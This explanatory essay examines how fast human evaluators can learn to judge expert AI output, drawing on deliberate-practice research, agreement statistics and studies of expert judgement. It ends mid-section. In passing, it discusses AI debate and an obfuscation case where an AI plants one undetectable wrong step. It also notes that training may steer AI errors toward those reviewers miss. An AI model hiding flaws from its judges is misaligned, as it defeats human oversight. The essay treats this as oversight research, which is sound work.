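# How quickly can human evaluators become competent judges of expert AI output?

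## What makes someone a competent judge of expert work?

An evaluator is a person who judges how good a piece of work is, whether by scoring, ranking, accepting or rejecting it. Teachers mark essays, referees assess papers for scientific journals, and senior programmers review their colleagues' code before it goes into use. Professions have mostly drawn evaluators from their own experienced members, on the assumption that years of doing the work also teach a person to judge it.

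AI systems now produce proofs, diagnoses, legal analysis and code at or above the level of specialists, and people still have to judge whether that work is good. Developers use these judgments to test new models and to train them. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the training process: models do tasks, human judges say which outputs they prefer, and those preferences serve as the training signal. An error that judges make consistently can therefore end up in the model's behaviour.

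Specialists who can give such verdicts are scarce and expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg reporting, says that in October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, and experts in condensed matter physics $170. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Developers could draw on a much larger pool if people outside a profession could learn to judge its work in a few weeks. If judging takes as long to learn as doing the work, the number of specialists limits how much AI work anyone can check.

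### Judging and doing

Evaluation skill is the ability to tell good work from bad in a field, and domain skill is the ability to produce good work in it. The two are easy to confuse because some people, such as experienced surgeons, usually have both, but a person can have one without the other. A football coach may spot faults in players who are far better than the coach ever was. A gifted mathematician may accept a student's muddled proof because she fills in the gaps without noticing.

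The skill of evaluating work might be easier to acquire than the skill of producing it, because checking is often easier than producing. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed one only requires making sure that each row, column and box holds the digits 1 to 9 once. The checker needs no solving technique, and any mistake will show up as a repeated digit. Software is an example closer to working life. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, argued in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are poor at finding all the bugs in a large body of code, but that once someone points to a possible bug, it is much easier to decide whether it is real.

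Checking work is often easier than producing it, but there are exceptions. Computer scientists use NP to mean the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check quickly, and most believe that some of these problems are far harder to solve than to check. But NP includes only quickly checkable problems by definition, so it doesn't show that checking is easy in general. Checking can even be harder than producing. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop.

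An everyday difficulty in judging expert work is finding a single error in a long argument. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and one of them is wrong. That error invalidates the proof, but a reader who has time to check only half the steps, chosen at random, has just an even chance of checking the wrong one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) describes an extreme case, in which an AI system splits a question into many smaller ones and answers exactly one of them wrongly. The system and an equally capable opponent both know that a flaw exists, but neither can find it with any feasible amount of computation.

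Omissions are a different problem because the work itself may not reveal them. A legal memo that leaves out the decisive precedent may read as well as a complete one, and an evaluator who has never heard of the precedent can't tell from the memo that it is missing. Checking is easy when faults are evident in the work, but finding other faults takes outside knowledge, some of which may be exactly what producers spend years acquiring.

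### A comparison of two times

How quickly evaluators can become competent is therefore a question about two quantities:

- **Time to judge:** the hours of instruction and practice after which a newcomer, meaning someone with little or no experience of the evaluation task, reaches a set accuracy on cases they have not seen before.
- **Time to produce:** the hours it takes to become competent at doing the work.

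The important quantity is the time it takes to learn to judge expert work divided by the time it takes to learn to do it. If that ratio were one in a hundred, developers could train judges as they need them. If newcomers can judge well only after they have learned to do the work, the ratio is at least one.

The required accuracy has to be set in advance, since almost anyone can quickly reach a low enough bar. The cases have to be new, because a person can memorise the answers to old ones without learning anything that transfers. The newcomer's existing expertise also matters. A doctor who has never graded an AI system's answers is new to evaluation but already has the medical expertise, so how quickly doctors learn is little evidence of how a history graduate would do with the same material.

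### What to check a verdict against

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires comparing their verdicts with a reference standard. The standard can be a known truth, a later outcome or the pooled verdict of experts, and each has a weakness.

The cleanest way to test a judge is to use cases where the truth is known. An experimenter plants a bug in a program, or asks a question whose answer is already settled, and sees whether the judge gets it right. But such cases are most plentiful where checking is already easy, and planted errors may not resemble the errors in real work. Even an accepted standard of truth can be unreliable. For endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body, doctors have historically checked other tests against surgery, sometimes with laboratory examination of the tissue. *The problem with the ‘truth’* (2026) points out that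 surgery and tissue examination have known limitations.

Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they arrive slowly and are partly due to luck, since a patient can die after the right treatment. They are also sometimes missing, and *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing clinical AI, lists incomplete follow-up as one source of distortion in diagnostic labels. Often an outcome exists only for work that the judge approved; a journal editor, for example, seldom learns whether a rejected paper was right.

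An evaluator can agree with experts and still be wrong. An AI system that learns from one radiologist's labels may only reproduce that radiologist's opinion, as *The problem with the ‘truth’* notes, and a human trainee could do the same. Experts' labels may also not match patients' outcomes, according to *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023). Pooling several experts' opinions removes some individual errors but not those the whole group shares. A 2025 commentary, *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticised a study that compared AI software with veterinary radiologists reading scans of cats and dogs. The study took the median opinion of the radiologists (fewer than six per case on average) and the AI software as the correct answer, so the software's own output helped determine the answer it was scored against.

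Two trainees can agree with an expert panel equally often and still differ in accuracy. Suppose the panel is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, and each trainee agrees with it on 90% of all the cases. If every disagreement falls on a case the panel got wrong, the trainee is right on all of them. If every disagreement falls on a case the panel got right, the trainee is right on only 80%.

### Measuring a judge

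Even with a perfect reference standard, the share of verdicts that are correct is a poor measure of a judge. Two better measures are the hit rate, which is the share of flawed work that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound work that the judge wrongly flags. If 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, a judge with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10% is right about 880 answers, while a judge who flags nothing is right about 900.

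| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Sound answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

More than half of the 160 flags are mistaken. The judge is still useful, because the share of flawed answers falls from 10% overall to 3.6% among the 840 that pass. Yet the judge is right on 88% of the answers, while a person who accepted every answer without reading it would be right on 90%.

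Cohen's kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this by discounting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance (*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, 2025). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

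Cohen's version calculates chance agreement as if the judge flagged answers at random but at their usual rate. The judge in the example flags 16% of answers, and 10% are flawed, so pₑ is 0.16 × 0.10 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.772. With pₒ at 0.88, kappa is about 0.47. For the person who accepts everything, pₒ and pₑ are both 0.90, so kappa is zero. These scores depend heavily on how chance is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025) also gives a version in which each party tosses a fair coin, which fixes pₑ at 0.5 and gives the person who accepts everything a score of 0.8.

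Kappa also depends on how common flaws are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers are flawed and the judge's hit and false alarm rates stay the same, the judge flags 106 answers, of which 7 are flawed, and kappa drops to about 0.10 even though the judge is no worse than before. This makes kappas from different studies hard to compare. It also means that as AI systems improve and make fewer errors, a growing share of the answers their judges flag will be false alarms. UK AISI warns that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they see is fine, so the hit rate may fall too.

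A change in the hit rate alone can mislead, because a judge can raise it just by becoming more suspicious. *Can we trust the judge* proposes using signal detection theory to model the human judges of AI systems. The theory separately measures how well a person tells flawed work from sound work and how readily they flag anything. In the standard version of the theory, the judge in the example could catch 87% of flaws just by becoming stricter, but would also wrongly flag 25% of sound answers. Training that raises both rates in this way has made the judge more cautious but no better at telling flawed work from sound work.

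A judge's hit rate also depends on the kind of flaws being judged. Someone who catches 70% of the errors that human professionals make may do much worse on an AI system's errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives a reason to expect this: training pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Calibration is the match between how confident judges are and how often they are right. About 80% of the verdicts that a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is separate from discernment. If 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, a judge who accepts them all with 90% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated but catches no errors. Anyone who works with a system that is usually right may be tempted to do this. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied evaluators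 in that position, who knew that the model was correct most of the time but not always. UK AISI asks whether developers could train better models by giving more weight to confident verdicts, which would help only if the judges are well calibrated.

### How the question entered AI safety

Much of the early work on aligning AI with human wishes focused on the machines, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) focused on the people. Its main case is debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a human picks the winner. Training rewards whatever persuades the judge, so debate can be no better than the human's judgment.

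"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" asks how well a randomly chosen person would judge without training, whether good judges can be told from bad ones, whether judging ability carries over from one field to another, and whether practice or instruction could improve it. It does not assume that experts would be the best judges. According to the paper, expertise often fails to transfer between fields, but the ability to weigh an argument might. Debate is meant for questions that have no other source of truth, and on those questions nobody can score the judge. The paper therefore proposes starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know and the judges do not.

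Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find, train or assemble "superjudges", modelled on the superforecasters in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and improved with practice. Unlike most social scientists, developers do not need to describe people as they are, and can train or drop judges who do badly. But Irving and Askell could not rule out needing tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions, and at that scale the hours of training per person become a serious burden.

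They also suspected that debate succeeds only with judges above some threshold of ability, because it amplifies the strengths or weaknesses a judge already has. A judge who corrects a bias once someone points it out would reach better answers than they could alone, while a judge who enjoys having the bias confirmed would reward the debater who plays to it. Majority voting has a similar threshold. If 101 people vote independently and each is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time.

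The threshold for debate remains a conjecture. Irving and Askell called it only an intuition. They said the range between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short. They also didn't know whether people are above or below it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues claim in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop, that as AI systems overtake people in many fields, those who give feedback can no longer tell whether the outputs are correct, helpful or safe. This claim is sweeping, and testing it would require measuring hit rates and false alarm rates for particular judges in particular fields, before and after training.

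## How long does it take to acquire the skill being judged?

We can compare the time it takes to learn to judge expert work with the time it takes to learn to do it. The best-known estimate of the latter is 10,000 hours. The number goes back to a study of violin students in West Berlin, which Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer reported in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993). They attributed outstanding performance to the amount of one particular kind of practice, and left very little room for inborn talent.

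### Deliberate practice

Ericsson and colleagues divided activities in a field into work, play and deliberate practice. People work for pay or prizes, and they mostly stick to methods they already trust because mistakes can have serious consequences. They play because they enjoy it. Deliberate practice consists of exercises designed to improve a learner's performance. The exercises must suit what the learner already knows, and the learner must want to improve, concentrate, get immediate feedback, and repeat the same or similar tasks. Ideally, a teacher diagnoses the learner's errors and picks the next exercise.

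In a three-hour baseball game, a batter may face only 5 to 15 pitches, of which one or two test a particular weakness. In three hours with a dedicated pitcher, the same batter can face several hundred pitches and work on that weakness systematically.

People can do a job for years without getting close to their best performance. Ericsson and colleagues cite typesetters with about ten years' experience whose performance rose by between 58% and 97% over 20 weeks under a bonus scheme. Some of that gain may have come from extra effort rather than skill, but the typesetters clearly still had a lot of room to improve after ten years of daily work.

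Deliberate practice is also tiring. In the training studies that Ericsson and colleagues reviewed, learners gained less from each hour of practice beyond two a day, and almost nothing beyond four. At four hours every day, 10,000 hours would take nearly seven years.

### The violinists

Professors at West Berlin's music academy nominated the violin students who might become international soloists, and ten took part. The researchers matched them by age and sex with ten good violinists from the same department and ten from the music education department, which had lower admission standards. The students averaged about 23 years old, and all had played for at least ten years. Each student estimated how many hours a week they had practised alone in each year since starting the violin.

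By age 18, the best violin students had practised for an average of 7,410 hours, the good ones for 5,301 and the future music teachers for 3,420. Ten middle-aged violinists from leading Berlin orchestras recalled an average of 7,336 hours by the same age, nearly the same as the best students. Ericsson and colleagues concluded that differences in practice largely account for differences in performance, even among experts.

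The study was small and relied on memory. The students knew its purpose, and nothing in the paper suggests that the interviewers were unaware of each student's group. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study in Cleveland with 13 violinists per group. Its interviewers did not know which group a violinist was in, and the violinists did not know that there were groups.

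| Average hours of practice alone by age 18 | West Berlin, 1993 | Cleveland, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Best violinists | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good violinists | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished violinists | 3,420 | 4,558 |

The less accomplished group had again practised far less than the others. The good violinists had practised somewhat more than the best, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Practice accounted for 26% of the variance in how well the violinists played. Macnamara and Maitra put the figure for the original 1993 study at 48%, but the test results printed in that paper imply about 38% when all three groups are compared, so the drop may be smaller than their figure suggests.

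Individual students also varied very widely around these averages. One of the best Cleveland violinists had practised for only 3,978 hours by age 18, while one of the less accomplished had practised for 10,972. The Berlin students probably varied a great deal too. Ericsson later gave a 95% interval of 2,894 to 11,926 hours for the best group. The original test results fit this interval much better as the spread among individual students than as an interval for the group's average, which is how Macnamara and Maitra describe it.

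### How 10,000 hours became a rule

In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned the Berlin study into a rule, calling 10,000 hours the magic number of true expertise. The best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice by age 20, but the total depends on the age chosen, and at 18 it was 7,410. It is also an average rather than a minimum, and it describes students still in training. The researchers also regarded the good violinists, who had practised much less, as experts.

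Ericsson and Harwell (2019), in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, object that Gladwell never mentioned deliberate practice and that his examples included public performances and ordinary work. They also say that winning an international piano competition takes closer to 25,000 hours. Ericsson was less careful in an earlier article he co-wrote for the *Harvard Business Review*, which gave 10 years, or 10,000 hours, as the minimum for winning international competitions (quoted in Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020, *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*).

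The violinists probably overestimated their hours as well. The two stronger Berlin groups estimated that they currently practiced 29.8 hours a week, but recorded 24.3 in their diaries. If they overestimated their practice in earlier years by the same proportion, a violinist who reported 10,000 hours would have practiced about 8,200.

### How much do differences in practice explain?

Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) looked beyond violinists in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, pooling 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They defined deliberate practice as any structured activity that a teacher or learner had created to improve performance. Their 2018 corrections changed the results very little.

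| Field | Variance explained, 2014 | Corrected | Results pooled in 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 26% | 24% | 11 |
| Music | 21% | 23% | 28 |
| Sports | 18% | 20% | 60 |
| Education | 4% | 5% | 51 |
| Professions | under 1% | 1% | 7 |

Most of the expert work that AI systems now produce, such as diagnoses, legal analysis and code, belongs in the last row. That row has the least evidence, with seven results from only 321 people. The corrected figure for all fields together is 14%.

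The 2014 analysis also found that practice mattered more where the task was predictable. Practice explained 24% of the variance in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. If the same pattern holds in the professions, hours of practice will predict skill at routine work better than skill at handling unusual cases.

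Chess gives a more direct measure of how much learners differ, because players have ratings and master is a defined level. Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli (2007) surveyed 90 members of a chess club in Buenos Aires. Hambrick and colleagues report that the players who became masters had needed between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice, including group practice, a nearly eightfold range. Ericsson and Harwell prefer to count only solitary study. They suggest that some players had periods of playing socially and studying little, which would add hours without adding much skill. That may explain part of the range, but the range for solitary study alone was 1,612 to 14,196 hours, which is slightly wider in relative terms, at almost ninefold.

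### The dispute over what to count

Ericsson's main objection to the critics was that they had combined unlike activities. *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016) had found that practice explained 18% of the variance in performance among athletes in general but only 1% among those at national level or above. In *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice*, Ericsson (2016) replied with the example of one included study, where correlations with performance ranged from −0.51 to 0.62 depending on the activity, and the activities included watching games on television. Macnamara and her co-authors had averaged these correlations to 0.17, which hides the effect of coaching. According to Ericsson and Harwell, international athletes in that study had received eight times as much individual coaching as state-level athletes, who had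 watched nearly twice as much of their sport on television.

Older pianists provide further evidence that an hour of practice doesn't always add the same amount of skill. Ericsson and Harwell describe a group of older professionals who had practised alone for an average of 57,739 hours, against 17,927 for young experts, yet played no better on the researchers' tests. Much of the older pianists' later practice had maintained their skill rather than improved it. Ageing may also have offset some of the benefit, so the comparison can't show how much the extra hours improved their playing.

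Ericsson and Harwell then reanalysed the 2014 data under stricter rules. They kept a result only if it measured reliably superior performance, if the practice aimed to improve that same performance, and if people had practised alone or under individual supervision. Only 14 of the 157 results met these rules. Among those 14, practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error.

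The correction rests on the fact that random errors in two measurements weaken the correlation between them. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences rather than error. Ericsson and Harwell assumed a reliability of 0.6 for remembered practice and 0.8 for performance, and divided the variance explained by the product of the two:

0.54² / (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

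Here 0.54 is the correlation between practice and performance, and 0.6 is the assumed reliability of people's estimates of their past practice. The result depends heavily on the 0.6, which Ericsson and Harwell chose because memories of practice 15 or 20 years ago are probably worse than recent ones. Ericsson had earlier written that the reliability of such estimates was typically between 0.7 and 0.8. Using 0.8 instead of 0.6 gives a corrected figure of 46%. Whether practice explains more or less than half of the differences between performers therefore depends on how well people remember their childhood practice, which nobody has measured properly.

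Memory errors can also inflate the correlation between practice and skill. Hambrick, Altmann and colleagues (2014) point out in *Facing facts about deliberate practice* that skilled people may infer from their skill that they must have practised a lot. In the 2014 meta-analysis, practice explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past, but 5% when participants or a computer logged the hours as they went. The logged studies may have differed in other ways, but we would expect this gap if skilled people overestimate how much they practised.

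The critics also answered that Ericsson kept changing his definition of deliberate practice. In their reply, *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016), they accused him of contradictions, omissions and errors. Hambrick and colleagues later documented that his definition sometimes required a teacher to design the practice and sometimes let performers design their own. In one commentary, Ericsson rejected 87 of the 88 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis, including several of his own that he had cited as evidence for deliberate practice.

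The evidence so far suggests that having a teacher makes little difference to these correlations. In Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, practice correlated with performance at 0.56 when a teacher or coach guided it and 0.51 when nobody did, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among the Cleveland violinists, teacher-designed practice explained 23% of the variance, compared with 26% for all solitary practice. A teacher may still help in ways that a count of hours doesn't measure, for example by making each hour more useful.

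Both sides agree that nobody becomes an expert without long training. Their dispute has done very little to clarify how professionals learn, because none of the 14 results that met Ericsson and Harwell's standards came from a profession.

### What "variance explained" does and doesn't say

Variance explained measures differences between the people in a sample, so the figure of 1% for professions doesn't mean that training hardly matters to a doctor or lawyer. If everyone in a music class practises for exactly 1,000 hours, practice explains none of the differences in how well they play, even if none of them could play a note without it.

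Suppose that every learner gains 10 points for each 100 hours of practice, and that differences in talent add variation with a standard deviation of 20 points. If the learners' hours are spread evenly between 900 and 1,100, practice explains about 8% of the variance in scores. If the hours are spread evenly between 0 and 2,000, practice explains about 89%, even though each hour still adds the same number of points.

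The figure for the professions may be low partly because people usually have to complete a long course before they can work in them, so their training varies little. Ericsson and Harwell argue that a narrow range of training may also explain why practice accounted for so little among elite athletes. In both cases, the lack of a correlation is weak evidence about what would happen to someone with no training.

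*More confusion about deliberate practice* (Hambrick and Macnamara, 2019) separates the claim that a person improves with practice, which both sides accept, from the claim that people who practise equally should expect to end up equally good, which appears to be false. If practice explains 24% of the variance in performance, as in games, the standard deviation among people with identical practice is still about 87% of that in the whole group.

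A training programme therefore can't use variance explained to work out how many hours its average learner will need. It needs a learning curve, which tracks the same people's performance as their hours increase. The low percentages do suggest that any average will fit many individuals badly, and that a programme would do better to test its trainees than to count their hours.

### Competence and eminence

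Most of the numbers so far concern people near the top of their field. Ericsson and colleagues distinguished experts, who have mastered a field's existing knowledge and techniques, from eminent people, who add to them. Many jobs require less than either. For example, a patient needs a competent doctor, who may be far from the best in the country.

The distinction matters because learning usually slows down. In many laboratory tasks, performance improves with practice according to a power law, in which each tenfold increase in practice reduces errors or response time by the same proportion. As an illustration, suppose that a learner's error rate after *h* hours is

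error = 40% × *h*^(−0.3)

| Hours of practice | Error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 2.5% |

The first 100 hours of training bring the error rate down to 10%, and the next 900 lower it only to 5%. Training therefore takes a few weeks if a 10% error rate is good enough, but years if the rate must be 2.5%.

Small differences between learners also lead to large differences in the time they need. A learner with an exponent of −0.2 instead of −0.3 starts at the same 40% error rate but needs about 1,000 hours to reach 10%, ten times as long. Such differences could produce a spread like the one among chess masters even if everyone can learn.

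Learning is often less smooth than the formula predicts. Telegraph operators learning Morse code in the 1890s stopped improving for long periods, and later researchers found that better training could avoid these plateaus. A change of method can also matter more than extra hours. In a study Ericsson helped run, a college student trained for more than 200 hours to remember strings of random digits, and went from about 7 digits to about 80 after working out an efficient way to store and retrieve them. Another participant, who only repeated the digits to himself, barely improved.

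### From performers to judges

Research on deliberate practice mostly measures how well people perform, so it shows how long they take to learn a skill but provides little evidence about how quickly they learn to judge it. The time needed to learn a skill also varies widely between people. If learning to judge chess at master level took one hundredth of the time it takes to become a master, it would take about 30 hours based on the fastest player in the Buenos Aires study and about 236 hours based on the slowest. For law, medicine and programming, these studies do not provide even a range this rough.

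A few of the people studied in this literature judge things for a living. Ericsson and colleagues list livestock evaluation and X-ray diagnosis among the fields in which the best performers have more than ten years' experience. This doesn't show how soon an ordinary livestock judge becomes good enough. Nor does it show that the best needed all ten years, since people can spend a long time in a job without improving.

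Football referees are an especially useful case because they judge play without taking part in it. One study in the 2014 meta-analysis recorded how many hours referees had trained. According to Ericsson and Harwell, the study's researchers remarked that most of those hours had little to do with making accurate calls, and recommended that referees get more practice making decisions outside matches.

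Evidence from music also suggests that people mainly improve at what they practise. Ericsson and Harwell cite a study of sight-reading, which means playing an unfamiliar piece without preparation. Sight-reading skill correlated at 0.63 with hours spent accompanying others, but at only 0.32 with hours of deliberate practice, which was not statistically significant. The study had only 16 musicians, so the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. If it is real, evaluators might learn faster by practising evaluation than by producing the kind of work they will judge.

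Ericsson and Harwell, on the other hand, treat judgment as part of performance. A violinist practising alone has to hear the difference between the sound she wants and the sound she has just made, or she won't know what to change. They describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine who could not recognise their own mistakes. The children played their pieces through a few times and hardly improved. On this view, people need some ability to judge before they can perform, so judging would be quicker to learn. But music students have a teacher who corrects their ear every week, and they judge pieces they are trying to play themselves. A newcomer judging a legal memo may have neither advantage.

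A course for evaluators could easily reproduce the conditions for deliberate practice. It could give trainees a series of answers with known flaws, at a suitable difficulty, and reveal the flaws after each verdict. Most evaluators rarely get such immediate feedback in their ordinary work.

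## What must experience provide before it improves judgement?

Years of work make some professionals better judges and others only more confident. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can often tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests show it. When the psychologist Daniel Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt that he knew each one and could foresee how they would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

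Both cases appear in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had spent his career studying skilled professionals such as fire commanders, while Kahneman had spent his studying errors of judgement. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but found they mostly agreed.

### Stable cues and good feedback

According to Kahneman and Klein, experience produces skilled intuition only under two conditions. The work must contain valid cues, meaning observable features that reliably go with the thing being judged. People must also have a chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and unambiguous feedback. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, so a fire commander can learn to predict the collapse. A stock trader has no such sign to learn, because the share price already reflects any useful public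 information.

A cue can be valid without being certain. Good poker players lose many hands that they played well, but their choices improve their results over many games. Where valid cues are missing, though, knowledge and experience don't help. The political scientist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think the experts failed because nobody can forecast large historical developments far ahead.

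Weather forecasters have both cues and feedback. The blog post *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who explains that a meteorologist knows how weather systems develop and soon learns whether a forecast was accurate. But Kahneman and Klein note that forecasters predict temperature and rain more successfully than hail. Hail is rarer, so forecasters get less practice with it, though it may also be harder to predict.

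Kahneman and Klein call this unevenness "fractionated expertise" and think most professions have it. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Someone who judges one kind of AI output well may need a separate test before judging another.

Confidence is a poor substitute for such a test, because people tend to feel sure when the information in front of them is consistent, even if it is sparse or unreliable. A fluent, internally consistent AI answer could therefore make evaluators more confident than they should be.

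Judges can also know the right cues but apply them inconsistently. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used 11 personality test scores to diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's diagnoses to imitate how that clinician weighed the scores. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They were based only on the clinicians' own habits, but they always produced the same diagnosis from the same scores.

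### Which professions learn

James Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds of work. Psychologists who study thinking had often chosen experts such as physicists, whose problems are stable. Researchers who study decisions had mostly chosen people who predict human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists.

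Shanteau found evidence of expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, mathematicians and accountants. Experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some of their tasks and badly at others.

The successful groups tended to judge things rather than behaviour, and to face repetitive, predictable problems with feedback available. These features often occur together, so Shanteau's lists can't show how much each one matters. Grain, for instance, is static and also comes in many similar samples. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making*, however, that researchers have come to agree since the 1990s that expert judgement develops only under certain conditions.

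### Kind and wicked environments

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. In the early 20th century, a New York doctor became known for diagnosing typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

Hogarth used this story to introduce wicked learning environments, where feedback is poor, misleading or missing, in contrast to kind ones, where it is accurate and plentiful. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) defines the difference by comparing the cases people learn from with the cases they later have to judge. The environment is kind if the two differ only by chance, and wicked if they differ systematically, in which case more experience may not help.

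Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a manager who hires people with high test scores. The manager never learns how the rejected applicants would have performed. If the new employees get excellent mentors, they may do well for reasons unrelated to the test. And if the local university lowers its standards, lessons from earlier applicants may no longer apply.

People who rate AI output could face similar problems. Suppose users complain about bad answers a rater passed, but nobody rechecks the answers she rejected. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, she might hear about the 30 flawed answers she passed but would never hear about the 90 sound ones she wrongly flagged. Every correction would push her to be stricter, even though most of her flags were already mistaken. Her experience could also go out of date when the developer releases a new model that makes different errors.

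Hogarth and colleagues recommend deliberately building kind environments. In one line of research, people answered probability problems that most people get wrong. Their answers became quite accurate when they watched simulated outcomes one after another instead of only reading a description.

### Experience without much improvement

Therapists often get poor feedback. A client who stops coming may have recovered or given up. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) pooled 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians to see whether experience made their judgments about mental health and other psychological issues more accurate. It counted both education and clinical work as experience.

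More experienced clinicians were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. If accuracy follows a bell curve, the average clinician in the more experienced group would outperform only about 55% of the less experienced group. Spengler and colleagues describe the gain as almost 13%, but this is probably a relative figure, since a common conversion turns 0.12 standard deviations into success rates of 47% and 53%, a difference of six percentage points. Studies from 1997 to 2010, covering another 6,685 clinicians, gave a similar result of 0.16 standard deviations.

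These averages mostly compare people who already have some training, so rapid learning at the start may not show up in them. One of the largest effects in the analysis by Spengler and colleagues, 1.71 standard deviations, came from a 1988 study that compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot. A single study can't establish how quickly newcomers learn, but this one suggests that early training may matter far more than later years on the job.

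Evidence on doctors is more mixed. *Systematic Review* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) collected studies relating doctors' age or years in practice to their knowledge or quality of care. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality* (2021) reviewed later studies and found a very different pattern.

| Association between experience and quality | Studies from 1966 to 2004 | Studies from 2004 to 2020 |
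|---|---|---|
| Positive, at least in part | 2 (3%) | 27 (43%) |
| None | 13 (21%) | 22 (35%) |
| Negative, at least in part | 45 (73%) | 14 (22%) |
| Quality rose, then fell | 2 (3%) | Not reported |

In the earlier review, 55 of the 62 results concerned medical knowledge or adherence to standards of care, and the other seven concerned patients' health. All 12 studies of knowledge found that longer-serving doctors knew less. This may be because medicine had changed since they trained, and it doesn't show that practice had worsened their judgement. The later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found the clearest benefits of experience in safety, especially in surgery.

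Both reviews counted how many results went in each direction, which gives little information about the size of the effects. The study of patients' health that Choudhry and colleagues considered strongest covered 39,007 heart attack patients. Mortality rose by 0.5% for each year since the doctor had graduated, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero.

*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies covering more than 7 million people. Older surgeons' patients were generally less likely to die, though the differences were inconsistent and often insignificant. In the limited evidence from outside surgery, younger doctors' patients had lower mortality. Surgeons often see the results of a mistake within hours, so better feedback might explain the contrast. But older surgeons may operate on different patients,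 and every study had at least a moderate risk of bias.

### An hour of training for forecasters

The best evidence that brief training can improve judgment comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The volunteers then estimated the probability of events such as Italy's prime minister leaving office by a certain date. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

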